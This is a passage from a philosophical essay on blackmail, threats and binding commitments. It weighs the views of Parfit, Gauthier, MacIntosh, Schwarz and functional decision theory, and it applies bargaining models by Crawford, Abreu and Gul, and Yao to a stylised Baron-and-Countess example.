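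Moral or legal rules are one way to set the default. In *Blackmail*, Berman (2010) says that threatening to do something is ordinarily permissible if doing it is permissible, which he calls bargaining, and ordinarily impermissible if doing it is impermissible, which he calls extortion. By this rule, the man at the pond is an extortionist if he has a duty to rescue the child. But blackmail is the famous exception. Telling people about an affair is usually legal, and so is asking for money, but demanding money for your silence is a crime.

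Such rules also don't reliably pick out the threats it is wise to refuse. The state threatens thieves with prison, which is bad for them and expensive for the state. As one of Nesov's readers noticed, this is blackmail under a definition based on payoffs, but few people would advise thieves to ignore it. Armstrong likewise noted that many of the civil rights movement's boycotts could count as extortion under his own definition. So even if we show that the Baron is an extortionist, we still have to show that the Countess should refuse him.

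Another of Nesov's readers proposed asking what the other person would have done if he hadn't thought of you as someone who responds to incentives. By this test, a kind man who asks for $1,000 to save a drowning child is blackmailing you, because he would have saved the child anyway, whereas an AI that cares only about making paperclips is offering a trade, because it would have let the child drown. Somebody objected that "an agent incapable of responding to incentives" isn't well defined, since we don't know what such an agent does respond to.

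The proposal has a more serious problem with committed threateners. A committed Baron will reveal the affair if he isn't paid. Even if he thought the Countess couldn't respond to incentives, he would make his demand, she would not pay, and he would reveal the affair. The default is therefore exposure, and he is offering to spare her a loss of 100 for 10, so by this test he is a trader. But if we apply the test to the Baron before he went to the hypnotist, we get the opposite answer, because he would have had no reason to go if he thought she couldn't respond. To choose between these answers, we have to decide whether the Countess should respond to the Baron as he is now or as he was before he bound himself, which was already the issue in the argument from the origin of his commitment.

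In a later discussion, somebody suggested distinguishing extortion from trade by which reputation would help the target. A proposal is extortion if she would be better off being known not to respond, and trade if she would be better off being known to respond. This sorts most everyday cases correctly. But it defines extortion as the kind of demand that a target benefits from being known to refuse, so it would be circular to argue that refusal benefits the target because the Baron is an extortionist. One commenter had warned Nesov about this in 2010, suggesting that he couldn't find a satisfactory definition because he wanted one that made it rational to resist blackmail and irrational to attempt it.

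The most successful attempt starts from a game in which nobody can commit to anything. In the Countess's case, this game has only one equilibrium, meaning one pair of choices that neither person would want to change alone. The Baron does better by keeping quiet whatever the Countess does, so she doesn't pay, and both get 0. The reader who proposed this approach calls a player "too pushy" if his binding threat leaves him better off than in the original game and the other player worse off. A Baron who collects 10 from the Countess meets both conditions.

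This test takes the power to commit away from both the Baron and the Countess, and the result is the outcome she prefers, so it favours her without assuming that she is in the right. He needs commitments to get anything from her, whereas she needs them only because he has them. That is probably the best case for treating the two sides differently. But the Baron can still ask why he should be guided by a game that neither of them is playing. The test also gives no answer when the game without commitments has several equilibria, as in Chicken, where either driver could be the one who swerves, or in haggling over a price.

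### A seller's lowest price

Armstrong explored the border between threats and haggling in the story about the letters and the vase. The Countess acquires the left winged sandal of the god Hermes, which is nearly worthless without the right one. The Baron sets out to get the right sandal and sell it to her at an inflated price. It costs him 19.98 silver pieces, and he has no other use for it. Once he has it, he commits to accepting no less than 20 by ordering his assistant to kill his prize kangaroo if he doesn't get that price. He isn't worried, because he knows the sandal is worth much more than that to the Countess.

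Armstrong asks whether this commitment is blackmail. The Baron would profit by selling for 19.99, so the commitment makes sense only if it forces the Countess to pay more, and she would prefer him not to have made it. It even leads to a threat in Parfit's sense, because if she offers 15, his refusal leaves both of them worse off than a sale would. But any shop with fixed prices sometimes turns down offers that would benefit both sides, so if the Countess refuses to deal with anyone who does this, she will have trouble buying everyday goods such as shoes.

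Whether the Baron has harmed her depends on the default. If the default is that she has no right sandal, a price of 20 is an ordinary offer. If the default is the price he would have accepted without the commitment, he may have cost her nearly 20, since he values the sandal at less than one silver piece. If the default is a world without the Baron, she might have found the sandal and bought it herself.

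A commenter on a later post by Armstrong favoured this last comparison, and asked whether you would regret having met the other person. You may be glad you met an insurer, but not a gangster who sells protection from himself. By this standard, the Baron's sandal business is extortion, but so is buying the last ticket to a concert and reselling it to the next person in the queue. Nesov's readers were also troubled by the nineteenth-century railways that put uncomfortable benches in third class to make people buy second-class tickets.

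Armstrong came to think that people struggle to identify extortion largely because they disagree about the default. He thought having some default matters more than having exactly the right one, because people can adjust their behaviour once they know what it is. This is sensible advice for a society choosing its laws, but it doesn't help two strangers who share no laws or customs, since each would want to choose the default, and the Baron would choose one that gets him paid.

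### An argument for the Baron

The asymmetries proposed so far all favour the Countess, but another favours the Baron. One policy weakly dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better. In the table with three policies on each side, selective refusal weakly dominates refusing everyone. The two differ only against a committed Baron, where the Countess loses 10 if she refuses selectively and 100 if she refuses everyone.

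Selective refusal also weakly dominates paying everyone, because a responsive Baron collects 10 from a Countess who always pays and nothing from one who refuses selectively. If she discards both dominated policies, only selective refusal is left. The Baron then gets 10 by committing himself and 0 otherwise, so he commits himself and she pays.

This argument doesn't work if we exchange the roles. For the Baron, committing is worse than staying responsive if the Countess refuses everyone, but better if she refuses selectively, so neither policy dominates. Anyone who claims that their positions are symmetrical therefore has to answer this argument, as does anyone who thinks that refusal has priority.

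### Barons who look before they commit

The usual answer is that the argument changes the Countess's policy while holding the Baron's fixed. If he goes to the hypnotist only after finding out how she treats people who have been there, her policy affects which kind of Baron she meets. We can represent this by adding a Baron who looks at her policy first and commits himself only if she would then pay. The table lists the Baron's payoffs first and leaves out the Countess who pays everyone.

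| | Refuses selectively | Refuses everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Never threatens, or is responsive | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Commits without looking | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |
| Looks, and commits if she would pay | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

Selective refusal no longer dominates refusing everyone, because the Countess loses 10 by it against a Baron who looks first. But looking first now weakly dominates the Baron's other policies, so he will look first if he discards dominated policies. The Countess then does best by refusing everyone, and he leaves her alone. Adding one row to the table therefore makes the same kind of reasoning favour the Countess.

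The two tables still have the same two stable outcomes. Dominance favours looking to see whether the other side is bound before you commit, since someone who looks never collides. But whoever looks also ends up adjusting to the other person. In the original table, only the Countess could look first, and she paid. The dominance argument therefore depends on which policies we allow each side.

It also matters how the Countess's policy influences the Baron. If she goes to the hypnotist in public and he hears about it before he decides, her choice is a cause of his, and she should take that into account under any decision theory. The case is harder if he predicted her policy and has already acted on his prediction. Selective refusal will now serve her at least as well as refusing everyone, whatever he has done. Likewise, in Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes gets you more whatever Omega has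 put in them.

Many people think this reasoning goes wrong when the other party's choice depends on yours. Besides blackmail, Schwarz discusses the prisoner's dilemma against a twin. Whatever your twin does, you gain by betraying him, but twins who both reason this way do worse than twins who both cooperate. Someone who would cooperate with a twin, or take only one box from Omega, has no reason to accept the dominance argument against a Baron who predicts well, though someone who would take both boxes probably should.

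Even those who reject the dominance argument need the Baron's choice to depend quite strongly on the Countess's policy. In Newcomb's problem, if one box can hold a million pounds and the other a thousand, their reasoning favours taking one box as long as Omega is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. The Countess needs a much stronger dependence, because she loses ten times as much by refusing a committed Baron as by paying him. Refusing everyone is better for her only if it makes her less than a tenth as likely to meet a committed Baron. If the Baron committed himself without considering her, her policy does not deter him, and the dominance argument is correct.

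## Whether it is rational to keep either commitment once it has failed

If the Baron threatens the Countess even though she has committed to refusing, her commitment has failed to deter him. If she then refuses, his commitment has failed to make her pay. She could still have saved 90 by paying, and he can still save 100 by keeping quiet. Either of them can change course like this if they have merely made up their mind, but not if they are under hypnosis.

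Many philosophers think a rational person can't intend to do something if she expects to have no good reason to do it when the time comes. If so, the Countess can bind herself without a hypnotist only if refusing will still be rational after the Baron has threatened her. Likewise, the Baron can bind himself without a hypnotist only if revealing the affair will still be rational after she has refused. If one of them could rationally keep a failed commitment and the other couldn't, their positions would differ in a way that doesn't depend on who committed first or on what counts as normal.

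### The bomb and the coconut

The best-known case is Parfit's story of the slaveholder with the bomb, which he tells in two parts. Two men live on a desert island. Neither can deceive the other, and neither ever does what he believes will be worse for himself. One of them turns himself into a threat-fulfiller. He has a bomb that could blow up the island, and he makes the other man work for him as a slave by threatening to set it off. The slave can't escape by killing him, because the bomb explodes unless the slaveholder regularly dials a secret number. The slaveholder only has to leave the slave's life worth living, since otherwise the slave would lose nothing by refusing.

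The slave frees himself by becoming a threat-ignorer. The slaveholder sees the change and stops threatening him, because he doesn't want to blow himself up for nothing. Parfit thinks the slaveholder was foolish not to be a committed threatener, but if he had been one, the change would have killed them both. Parfit thinks the slaveholder is unlikely to make a new threat, since that would clearly be worse for him too.

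In the second part, the slaveholder has a lapse of memory. He wants a coconut that the former slave has just picked, and he repeats his old threat. The former slave knows that the slaveholder always carries out his threats, but he keeps the coconut anyway, and the bomb kills them both.

Parfit thinks it was rational for the slave to become a threat-ignorer, because this was almost certain to free him, but irrational for him to keep the coconut, because this was disastrous for him and better for no one. Parfit calls the slave "rationally irrational". To change his disposition, the slave may have had to convince himself that ignoring threats is always rational. He had good reason to acquire this belief, but in Parfit's view that doesn't make it true.

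If Parfit is right, the Countess can be wise to bind herself to refuse and still be foolish to refuse a Baron who threatens her anyway. But the same standard applies to the Baron. The slaveholder gained a servant by becoming a threat-fulfiller but nothing by setting off the bomb. So Parfit's verdict on the two men's final acts gives neither side priority.

### Which dispositions are worth having

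Parfit does find a difference between the dispositions themselves. In an appendix, he concludes that if everyone were transparent and nobody had yet changed their dispositions, each person would probably do best to become both a threat-fulfiller and a threat-ignorer, as well as someone who keeps promises.

Suppose people start to become both threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers. The first person to change gains a great deal from fulfilling his threats, because everyone else still gives in to them. He gains nothing yet from ignoring threats, because nobody else makes credible ones. As others change too, fulfilling his threats becomes less useful and ignoring theirs becomes more useful. Once everybody has changed, he may do better to stop being a threat-fulfiller, since his threats no longer work and he might make one by mistake. But he should go on ignoring threats, or the others could exploit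 him. Parfit adds that everyone may now be worse off than if nobody had changed, although each person gained by changing.

This seems to favour refusal, because a disposition to ignore threats stays useful after a disposition to fulfil them has stopped being useful. But Parfit assumes that threat-fulfillers don't make threats when they expect to lose by it. If some of them have bound themselves to threaten everyone, people who ignore threats will suffer for it, and how often depends on how many such threateners there are.

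Parfit also remarks that we could describe a threat-ignorer as a special kind of threat-fulfiller, who has threatened to ignore other people's threats. On this description, the Countess has threatened the Baron with a result that is bad for both of them unless he leaves her alone. But a person who only ignores threats can never end up better off than if nobody had changed, whereas a person who fulfils threats can, at someone else's expense. This is a good reason to think better of the Countess than of the Baron, but it doesn't make refusing a committed Baron any less harmful.

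### Whether acts inherit their rationality

The philosopher David Gauthier rejected Parfit's verdict on the coconut. He thought we should judge dispositions by whether they make our lives go better, and judge acts by the dispositions they come from. On this view, if the slave was rational to become a threat-ignorer, he was also rational to keep the coconut.

Gauthier was mainly interested in promises. If you break your promises whenever you would gain from it, others will exclude you from agreements that benefit everybody. So it is in your interest to be trustworthy, and Gauthier inferred that it is rational to keep a promise even when breaking it would be better for you.

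Parfit distinguishes three versions of this view in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, an essay he finished in 1994 and published in 2001. The last two columns show whether each version makes it rational for the former slave to keep the coconut.

| Version | It is rational to act on a disposition if | The original story | The disposition once saved his life |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | you acquired it because you reasonably expected your life to go better | Yes | Yes |
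| (B) | you have reason to believe that acquiring it did make your life go better | No | Yes |
| (C) | you have reason to believe that having it now is making your life go better | No | No |

Gauthier first held (A) and accepted that the man should keep the coconut. He later moved to (B), under which we needn't stand by a disposition that we know has made our lives worse. Parfit then changed the story so that the man would have died years ago if he hadn't become a threat-ignorer, perhaps because he would have obeyed some fatal order. In this version, acquiring the disposition has made his life better on the whole, although it is about to kill him. So even under (B), he should keep the coconut.

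Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so the man will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. Without this detail, we might think that he loses little by dying, since he would otherwise be a slave again. Gauthier would have to agree that the man should now get rid of his disposition if he can. Parfit sees no reason why acting on the disposition should still be rational just because it was useful in the past.

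Version (C) gives the sensible answer, but it undermines Gauthier's defence of promises. Being trustworthy helps you while others are deciding whether to make an agreement with you. Once they have done their part, you may do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break your promise. Similarly, the Countess's commitment helps her while the Baron is deciding whether to threaten her, and his helps him while she is deciding whether to pay. Unless somebody else is watching, (C) gives neither of them a reason to keep a commitment that has failed.

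Parfit adapts another example from Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who sees him take it, realises that threats are now useless. While insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. On Gauthier's view, burning them is rational because it results from a state that was worth being in. Parfit finds this very hard to believe, because the drug would have deterred the robber just as well if the manuscripts had survived.

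Gauthier argued that we can't accept a policy while rejecting the acts it requires. Parfit answers that the policy requires only the intention or disposition, and that the acts are unwelcome side effects. This seems right about the drugged man. It is less clearly right about the Countess, because a Baron who expects her to change her mind after he threatens her won't be deterred. But even then her protection comes from what he expects her to do, and by the time she refuses, he has already made the threat.

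### Gauthier changes his mind

In 1984, Gauthier applied his view to nuclear deterrence. Suppose a country can make an attack less likely only by sincerely intending to retaliate. If the attack comes anyway, retaliating will just add to the deaths. Gauthier thought that forming the intention could be rational, because it was a good gamble, and that retaliating would then be rational too. By this standard, if the Baron had good reason to expect the Countess to pay, he should reveal the affair when she refuses.

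In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdrew this defence of threats but kept his defence of promises. He imagines two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each needs the other's help, and the second will help the first only if he believes the first will help him in return. The first promises to do so, but he is about to retire to Florida and will lose nothing by breaking his word. Gauthier thinks he should keep it, because even after returning the help he will be better off than if he had given no assurance and harvested alone.

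This suggests that you should keep a commitment if your life will then go at least as well as you would have expected it to go had you made no commitment. If keeping it will make your life go worse than that, the commitment was foolish, and you should do whatever is best for you now.

It can be rational to keep a commitment even if it wasn't the best one you could have made. Suppose you offer $100 for something worth $100 to you, and the owner hands it over before you learn that he would have accepted $50. You should still pay the $100, because you are no worse off than if you had made no offer. If you went back on every offer that turned out to be too generous, people who knew this wouldn't deal with you.

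Threats normally fail the test. The first farmer learns that his assurance has worked when the second helps with the harvest, but a threatener who is defied learns that he would have done better to keep quiet. Carrying out the threat would make him worse off still. Gauthier concluded that a rational person normally shouldn't carry out a failed threat. Since she can foresee this, she can't sincerely make the threat.

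Gauthier allowed an exception for threats that belong to a wider policy. A firm may lose money by retaliating against one competitor who cuts prices, but still be better off than if it had no policy of retaliating. In that case, it should retaliate. The exception doesn't cover what he called apocalyptic threats, which would harm the threatener more, if carried out, than the whole policy could benefit him. The slaveholder's bomb is presumably one of these.

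### The test applied to the Baron and the Countess

Suppose the Baron has threatened only the Countess, and she has refused. If he reveals the affair, he loses 100, whereas he would have lost nothing if he had never committed himself. Under the test, he therefore need not keep his commitment.

It also releases the Countess from her commitment if she is sure that the Baron will carry out his threat. She loses 100 by refusing. If she had never committed herself, a committed Baron would still have threatened her, and she would have paid him 10. Keeping her commitment therefore leaves her 90 worse off than if she had never made it, so she should pay.

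But the Countess has to decide before the Baron does. If she knows he will apply Gauthier's test after she refuses, his threat is as empty as if he had never bound himself. So if both follow the test and meet only once, she keeps her money without needing a commitment.

This is the best result for refusal under Gauthier's test, but it depends on the Baron being able to reconsider. If he has been to the hypnotist, he will reveal the affair if she refuses, regardless of the test, so a Countess who follows the test will pay him. The test therefore protects her only from Barons who have made up their minds but can still reconsider.

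Both of them can also pass the test if each has a policy, in which case she refuses and he carries out his threat. Suppose the Baron has threatened 21 women. Twenty have paid him 10 each, and the Countess has refused. If he reveals the affair, he is still 100 better off than if he had never threatened anyone, so he should reveal it. Now suppose that 21 Barons would have collected 10 each from the Countess if she had made no commitment, and that her policy of refusing has deterred all but this one. Refusing him leaves her 100 worse off, but without the policy she would have been 210 worse off, so she should refuse.

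The Countess would have done better as a selective refuser. She would have kept the same twenty Barons away and lost only 10 to this one. Her policy can still pass the test, because the test compares it only with having no commitment, not with other commitments. That comparison was sensible when the question was whether to pay the $100, but here it leaves out the less rigid policy that would have served her better.

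Gauthier suggested that the rational policy toward a would-be threatener may be to resist, and that threats might be altogether irrational among fully rational people. He didn't develop this suggestion, and his test doesn't establish it, because a Baron whose other victims pay him can pass the test as easily as the Countess can.

The rescue party is also a problem for this part of Gauthier's theory. Suppose the Countess's policy has saved her 200, and this is the last Baron she will ever meet. Under the test, she should still refuse him, because she remains better off than if she had never had the policy. Parfit could ask why money she saved years ago gives her a reason to lose another 90 today. Gauthier could reply that she couldn't sincerely have adopted the policy if she were going to abandon it at the last encounter. That is a good reply if the Barons could have predicted what she would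 do at the end, but if they couldn't, she would have saved the 200 anyway.

### Changing what you want

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argues that neither of Gauthier's theories supports the commitments it is meant to support. If the first farmer should adopt whatever intention makes his life go best, he should intend to return the favour until his neighbour has finished helping him harvest, and then drop that intention. The neighbour can foresee this, so he stays at home. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem. It also affects threats, because once the Countess has refused, the Baron does best to drop his intention to reveal the affair.

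MacIntosh also doubts that the 1994 theory improves on the 1984 one. Someone who refuses to make a threat avoids the small chance of having to carry it out. But if the threat was the only thing that could have prevented an attack, she has accepted a disaster that is certain to avoid one that is unlikely. Gauthier says she has no choice, because she can't rationally intend an irrational act. MacIntosh replies that the two theories disagree about which acts are irrational, so this argument can't show which theory is right.

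MacIntosh's most serious objection concerns people who get help to bind themselves. Under Gauthier's 1994 theory, the Baron can't rationally form the intention to carry out his threat, but he could arrange for somebody to brainwash him into wanting to carry it out. MacIntosh argues that the theory requires him to do this, because it would make his life go better, and also forbids it, because it would give him an intention that is irrational under the theory. The crime boss's appointment with the hypnotist is this kind of arrangement.

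Parfit thinks it can be rational to make yourself act irrationally, so he can say without contradiction that it can be rational for the crime boss to keep the appointment but irrational to publish. Gauthier can't easily say this, because he wanted a theory on which rational people never have to work around their own rationality.

MacIntosh proposes that people change what they want. A country that needs to deter an attack should come to want to punish attackers. If the attack comes, retaliating will serve the desires it has at the time, so both the intention and the act are rational. The reversion problem is less pressing, because someone who now wants to retaliate has no obvious reason to give up that desire.

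If this works for the Baron, it also works for the Countess. He can come to want to expose women who don't pay, and she can come to hate paying blackmail more than she hates scandal. If both change their desires before they meet, each will act rationally given the new desires but lose 100 as measured by the old ones.

### Functional decision theory

Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, the Countess should refuse even after the threat has arrived. Under causal decision theory, its most popular rival, she should ask what would happen if she paid or refused now. Functional decision theory instead evaluates the rule that produces her choice, so she should ask what would happen if the theory itself recommended paying or refusing in her situation. A blackmailer who was good at predicting the theory's followers would threaten them if it recommended paying,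 but would mostly leave them alone if it recommended refusing.

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz objects to the theory with a case of blackmail. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting what people will do, but not infallible. You are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing won't discourage anyone else. People who refuse are less likely to face blackmail, but you are already facing it, so Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay.

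He admits that he can't prove this from premises that both sides accept. Defenders of functional decision theory say that its followers do better, but Schwarz replies that this depends on how we measure success. Among people who are being blackmailed, those who pay do much better than those who refuse. Over a lifetime, those who refuse may do better, because they face less blackmail. But that also depends on who else is around. If somebody has set out to punish followers of the theory, an engineer who wanted to design a successful agent wouldn't make it follow the theory.

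One reader objected that an infallible blackmailer would never threaten a follower of functional decision theory, so the case in which she refuses and is ruined could never happen. Schwarz answered that he had meant a fallible blackmailer. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, and the blackmailer threatens nearly everyone who would pay him $1. Refusing is then the better policy on average only if he mistakenly threatens fewer than about one refuser in a million. If he threatens one in a thousand, refusers lose $1,000 on average to save $1, and functional decision theory should presumably tell them to pay. So Schwarz's example counts against the theory only if the blackmailer's mistakes are so rare that almost nobody ever has to refuse.

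Another reader passed on a different defence. A blackmailer may predict your choice by imagining you in detail, so when you seem to face a threat, you might exist only in his imagination. If the imagined you refuses, the real you never receives the threat. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

He would rather design an agent that follows causal decision theory but cares about more than money. If a blackmail victim is proud enough to prefer ruining the blackmailer to paying him, refusing is rational by ordinary standards, and blackmailers will avoid her. This resembles MacIntosh's proposal and has the same difficulty, because a blackmailer can be proud too.

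According to the theory, whether the Countess should refuse a committed Baron depends on where his threat came from, as other defenders of refusal also hold. She should refuse if he bound himself because he predicted, accurately enough, that people who reason like her would pay.

The case is harder if the Baron also follows functional decision theory. He can ask what would happen if the theory recommended that people in his position commit themselves. The answer depends on whether the theory would then recommend that Countesses pay, and so on how changing its advice to Barons would change its advice to Countesses. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to work this out. They ask us to suppose that a mathematical function gives a result it doesn't give, and they say that how to reason from such suppositions is the theory's main open question. Until it is answered, we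 can't use the theory to determine whether the Baron or the Countess has priority.

A later proposal treats functional decision theory as a theory of commitment. Both sides agree that if you could bind yourself in advance never to pay, and blackmailers would know it, you often should. So you could make one very general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to bind yourself to do. If a blackmailer then threatens you, you refuse out of something like loyalty to your past self, without having to claim that refusing is rational at that moment. This comes close to Parfit's view of the man with the coconut. It also removes much of the disagreement with Schwarz, who can accept that a commitment was worth making without accepting that the resulting act is rational.

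The proposal doesn't help a Countess who first hears of it while holding the Baron's letter. She has made no such commitment, and making one now would leave her 90 worse off. Under functional decision theory, as Schwarz describes it, she should still refuse if the Baron had predicted her well enough. The Baron can also make the general commitment. If most women in his city pay, he would have benefited from committing to threaten them all, so he will threaten the Countess and reveal the affair when she refuses.

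## When each commitment pays, given how many on the other side are bound

A Baron gains by committing himself to threaten the women of his city only if few enough of them are committed refusers. Suppose he has to bind himself before he knows which woman he will threaten. If a share *r* of the women are committed refusers and the rest pay, the payoffs from *The Blackmail Equation* give him an average of 10(1 − *r*) − 100*r* per threat. He breaks even when *r* is 1/11, the same chance of refusal that stops him from threatening a single Countess. In a city of 1,000 women, it takes at least 91 committed refusers to stop him.

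Suppose that if the Countess paid committed Barons, 100 of them would threaten her over her lifetime, and she would pay them 10 each, or 1,000 in total. If she refuses them all, she loses 100 to each one who still comes. Refusing therefore leaves her better off only if fewer than ten come, which means it must prevent more than 90 percent of the Barons who would otherwise commit themselves.

Let *g* be the payment, *B* what the Baron loses by revealing the affair, and *C* what the Countess loses if he does. The Baron gains by binding himself only if the share of committed refusers is below *g*/(*g* + *B*). The Countess gains by committing to refuse only if the share of committed Barons who would come anyway is below *g*/*C*. Each threshold depends on the payment and that person's own loss, though the Baron's holds only if *C* is large enough to make the Countess pay.

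| Payment demanded | Share of refusers that stops the Baron | Share of committed Barons her refusal must prevent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99% |
| 10 | 9% | 90% |
| 25 | 20% | 75% |
| 50 | 33% | 50% |
| 90 | 47% | 10% |

A few refusers can stop a Baron who asks for very little, but the Countess has little reason to refuse, since paying him is so cheap. If he asks for nearly everything she could lose, she risks little by refusing, but almost half the women in the city must refuse before he gives up.

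Because the crime boss has so little to lose, he stops only when more than 95 percent of mayors refuse. The mayor's condition is the same as the Countess's, because he also stands to lose 10 or 100. But that condition is much harder for him to meet unless the boss investigates him personally before making the video.

### Where committed threateners come from

Whether the Countess gains by refusing depends on how many committed Barons her refusal would prevent, which she can't tell from the number in the city. If the city has only one, and a branch made him that way, she doesn't gain by refusing him. If it has thousands, and each went to the hypnotist after checking that she pays people who have been there, she does gain by refusing.

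As defenders of refusal argue, Barons who bound themselves for gain would stop coming if they knew that nobody paid, but those bound by accident or temperament would still come. Even if refusal deters everyone who binds himself for gain, it is worthwhile only if fewer than a tenth of the committed Barons who would otherwise come are bound for some other reason. If 5 percent are, refusal has to deter about 95 percent of the rest.

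This is a strong reason for the exception proposed by a reader of *The Blackmail Equation*, that the Countess pays blackmailers whom nobody deliberately made that way. If she can recognise them, she can leave them out of the calculation and only needs to deter 90 percent of the Barons who would otherwise bind themselves for gain.

Barons who had already bound themselves when the Countess adopted her policy are a problem for her even if they did it for money. Suppose five of them have her letters, and none could have predicted that she would start refusing. Refusing all five leaves her 450 worse off than paying them. If her policy then prevents eight new Barons a year, it saves her 80 a year and takes nearly six years to make up that loss, so it could be foolish for a Countess of ninety even if it would be sensible for one of twenty. If the five Barons could have predicted her policy, though,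 she should also count the people it had already deterred.

### One refuser among many

A woman who commits to refusing protects herself if Barons investigate each woman before binding themselves. If they know only what share of women refuse, her commitment is unlikely to deter anyone, because in a city of 1,000 women it changes that share by a tenth of a percentage point.

In a city with 60 refusers, Barons bind themselves. A 61st refuser would deter none of them and would lose an extra 90 each time a Baron threatened her. A 91st refuser, however, would deter every Baron who binds himself for gain. Once there are well over 91, any one of them could become a selective refuser without bringing the Barons back, so each woman would prefer that the others do the refusing.

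This makes refusal hard to sustain. Suppose women copy whichever policy has served other women best. As long as there are enough refusers, selective refusers have no hypnotised Barons to pay, so the two groups do equally well until a falling branch injures a Baron's head. A refuser who meets him loses 100, while a selective refuser loses only 10. After enough such accidents, women start to abandon refusal, and when fewer than one in eleven still refuses, the other Barons come back. The remaining refusers then do even worse. Refusal can survive if Barons check each woman individually, if somebody compensates refusers, or if some women value refusing for its own sake.

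### Economic models in which both sides can commit

Economists have studied similar conflicts in bargaining, where two people each commit to claiming more than half of something. Schelling had observed that a bargainer may gain by making it hard for himself to back down. Crawford (1982) modeled this in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*. Two bargainers announce their demands at the same moment. If the demands add up to more than there is to share, each privately learns how large a penalty he would suffer for backing down, and then both decide at once whether to do so. If neither backs down, they get nothing.

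Disagreement can occur in this model even though both sides would prefer a deal. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, describes a more surprising result of Crawford's, that every equilibrium includes some chance of disagreement when backing down is unlikely to carry a large penalty. If your opponent will probably be able to back down, an aggressive demand is worth the risk, and he has the same reason to make one. The Baron's threshold is similar, since binding himself is most attractive when few women are bound.

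Dutta considers what happens if both bargainers learn, after their demands clash, how much the other would lose by backing down. If they can see that only one of them is unable to back down, the other has good reason to give way. Learning this wouldn't help a Baron and a Countess who have both been to the hypnotist, since neither can give way.

When people can break their commitments at some loss, the size of the demand matters too, because a large demand can make them keep a commitment they would break for a smaller one. Suppose the Countess has publicly sworn never to pay, and breaking her oath would embarrass her as much as losing 5. The Baron is certain to reveal her affair if she refuses, which would be as bad for her as losing 100. She will still pay him 10, but she won't pay 96, because she would lose 101 by paying and only 100 by refusing.

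Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen (2008) studied irrevocable commitments that cost a little to attempt, and found that both bargainers may be unable to avoid attempting them. In a simple case, two people are dividing $10. Each can try to commit to taking all of it, and the attempt works 80 percent of the time. If neither is committed, they split the money evenly.

Suppose your opponent tries to commit himself. If you don't try, you get $5 in the 20 percent of cases where he fails, an average of $1. If you do, you get $10 when only you succeed and $5 when you both fail, an average of $1.80. Trying is also better if he doesn't try. So unless an attempt costs more than 80 cents, both of you will try, and 64 percent of the time you will both succeed and get nothing. If attempts always succeeded, you would have no reason to pay for one when your opponent was sure to try.

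I don't think this result carries over to blackmail. Someone who faces a committed claim to the whole $10 gets nothing whether or not he gives way, so he loses nothing by colliding. The Countess loses 90 more by colliding than by paying. If the Baron is trying to bind himself, and she can't influence whether he tries, she does better not to try to bind herself. He also does better not to try if she is very likely to succeed. Commitment is riskier for both of them than for people dividing money, and each has more reason to find out what the other is doing.

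### Pretending to be bound

In Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul's (2000) model, each bargainer may be obstinate, meaning he will never lower his demand. Ordinary bargainers can pretend to be obstinate, so both sides hold out. Over time, each becomes more convinced that the other is really obstinate.

Suppose two people each demand $6 out of $10, and every week of delay reduces the value of what they get by 5 percent. Giving in now is worth $4, so waiting another week costs about 20 cents. Winning is worth $2 more than giving in, so each is willing to keep waiting if the other has a 10 percent chance of giving in each week. If each started with a 1 percent chance of being obstinate, about 46 weeks would pass before only obstinate people were still holding out. When obstinate types are very rare and their possible demands vary widely, bargainers typically lose little to delay, and what each gets depends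 on how patient he is.

When people can't all see each other's policies, pretence matters for blackmail, and a few people who really are bound may have a large effect on everyone else. The Countess will pay if the chance of exposure is just above 10 percent, so one truly committed Baron can enable almost nine bluffers to get paid too, provided she can't tell them apart. Similarly, one committed refuser can protect almost ten women who only claim to be committed.

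The long standoff applies less well to the Baron's case, because bargainers who are holding out can still reach a deal later, while the Baron can't take back a revelation.

### Waiting to see who is bound

Yao (2024), in *Brook no compromise*, studies commitments that permanently rule out a deal. Two political factions dislike a policy but must agree on one of two reforms to replace it, and each prefers a different one. A faction is soft if it would accept its rival's reform over keeping the policy, and hard if it wouldn't. Neither knows whether its rival is soft or hard. At random moments, a faction gets a chance to rule out one reform permanently. If it does, its rival must accept the other reform or let the negotiations fail. If both factions are hard, they never replace the policy.

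Hard factions commit at the first opportunity. Soft factions usually wait, even though they risk losing their preferred reform. A hard rival would be trying to commit from the start, so each day without a commitment makes it more likely that the rival is soft. With the numbers in one of Yao's examples, a soft faction that begins 80 percent sure its rival is hard waits until it is only 25 percent sure. This wait is nearly four times as long as a hard faction takes, on average, to commit or have its position leaked.

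A soft faction that commits too early may find that its rival is hard. In 2017, Republican leaders in the House of Representatives brought a bill to repeal part of the Affordable Care Act to the floor, confident that the conservative Freedom Caucus would support it. The caucus wanted a more radical repeal and withheld its votes, so the leaders withdrew the bill and the Act stayed in force.

How sure a faction has to be depends mainly on how much it prefers winning to giving way, divided by how much it prefers giving way to failure. In the blackmail case, the Baron gains 10 by winning and loses 100 by colliding, compared with giving way, so he should accept odds of up to one committed refuser to ten other women, or one in eleven. The Countess gains 10 by winning and loses 90 by colliding, compared with paying, so she should accept odds of up to one Baron she can't deter to nine she can, or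 one in ten. These thresholds are the same as before. Yao's formula also accounts for what a faction can expect if it waits.

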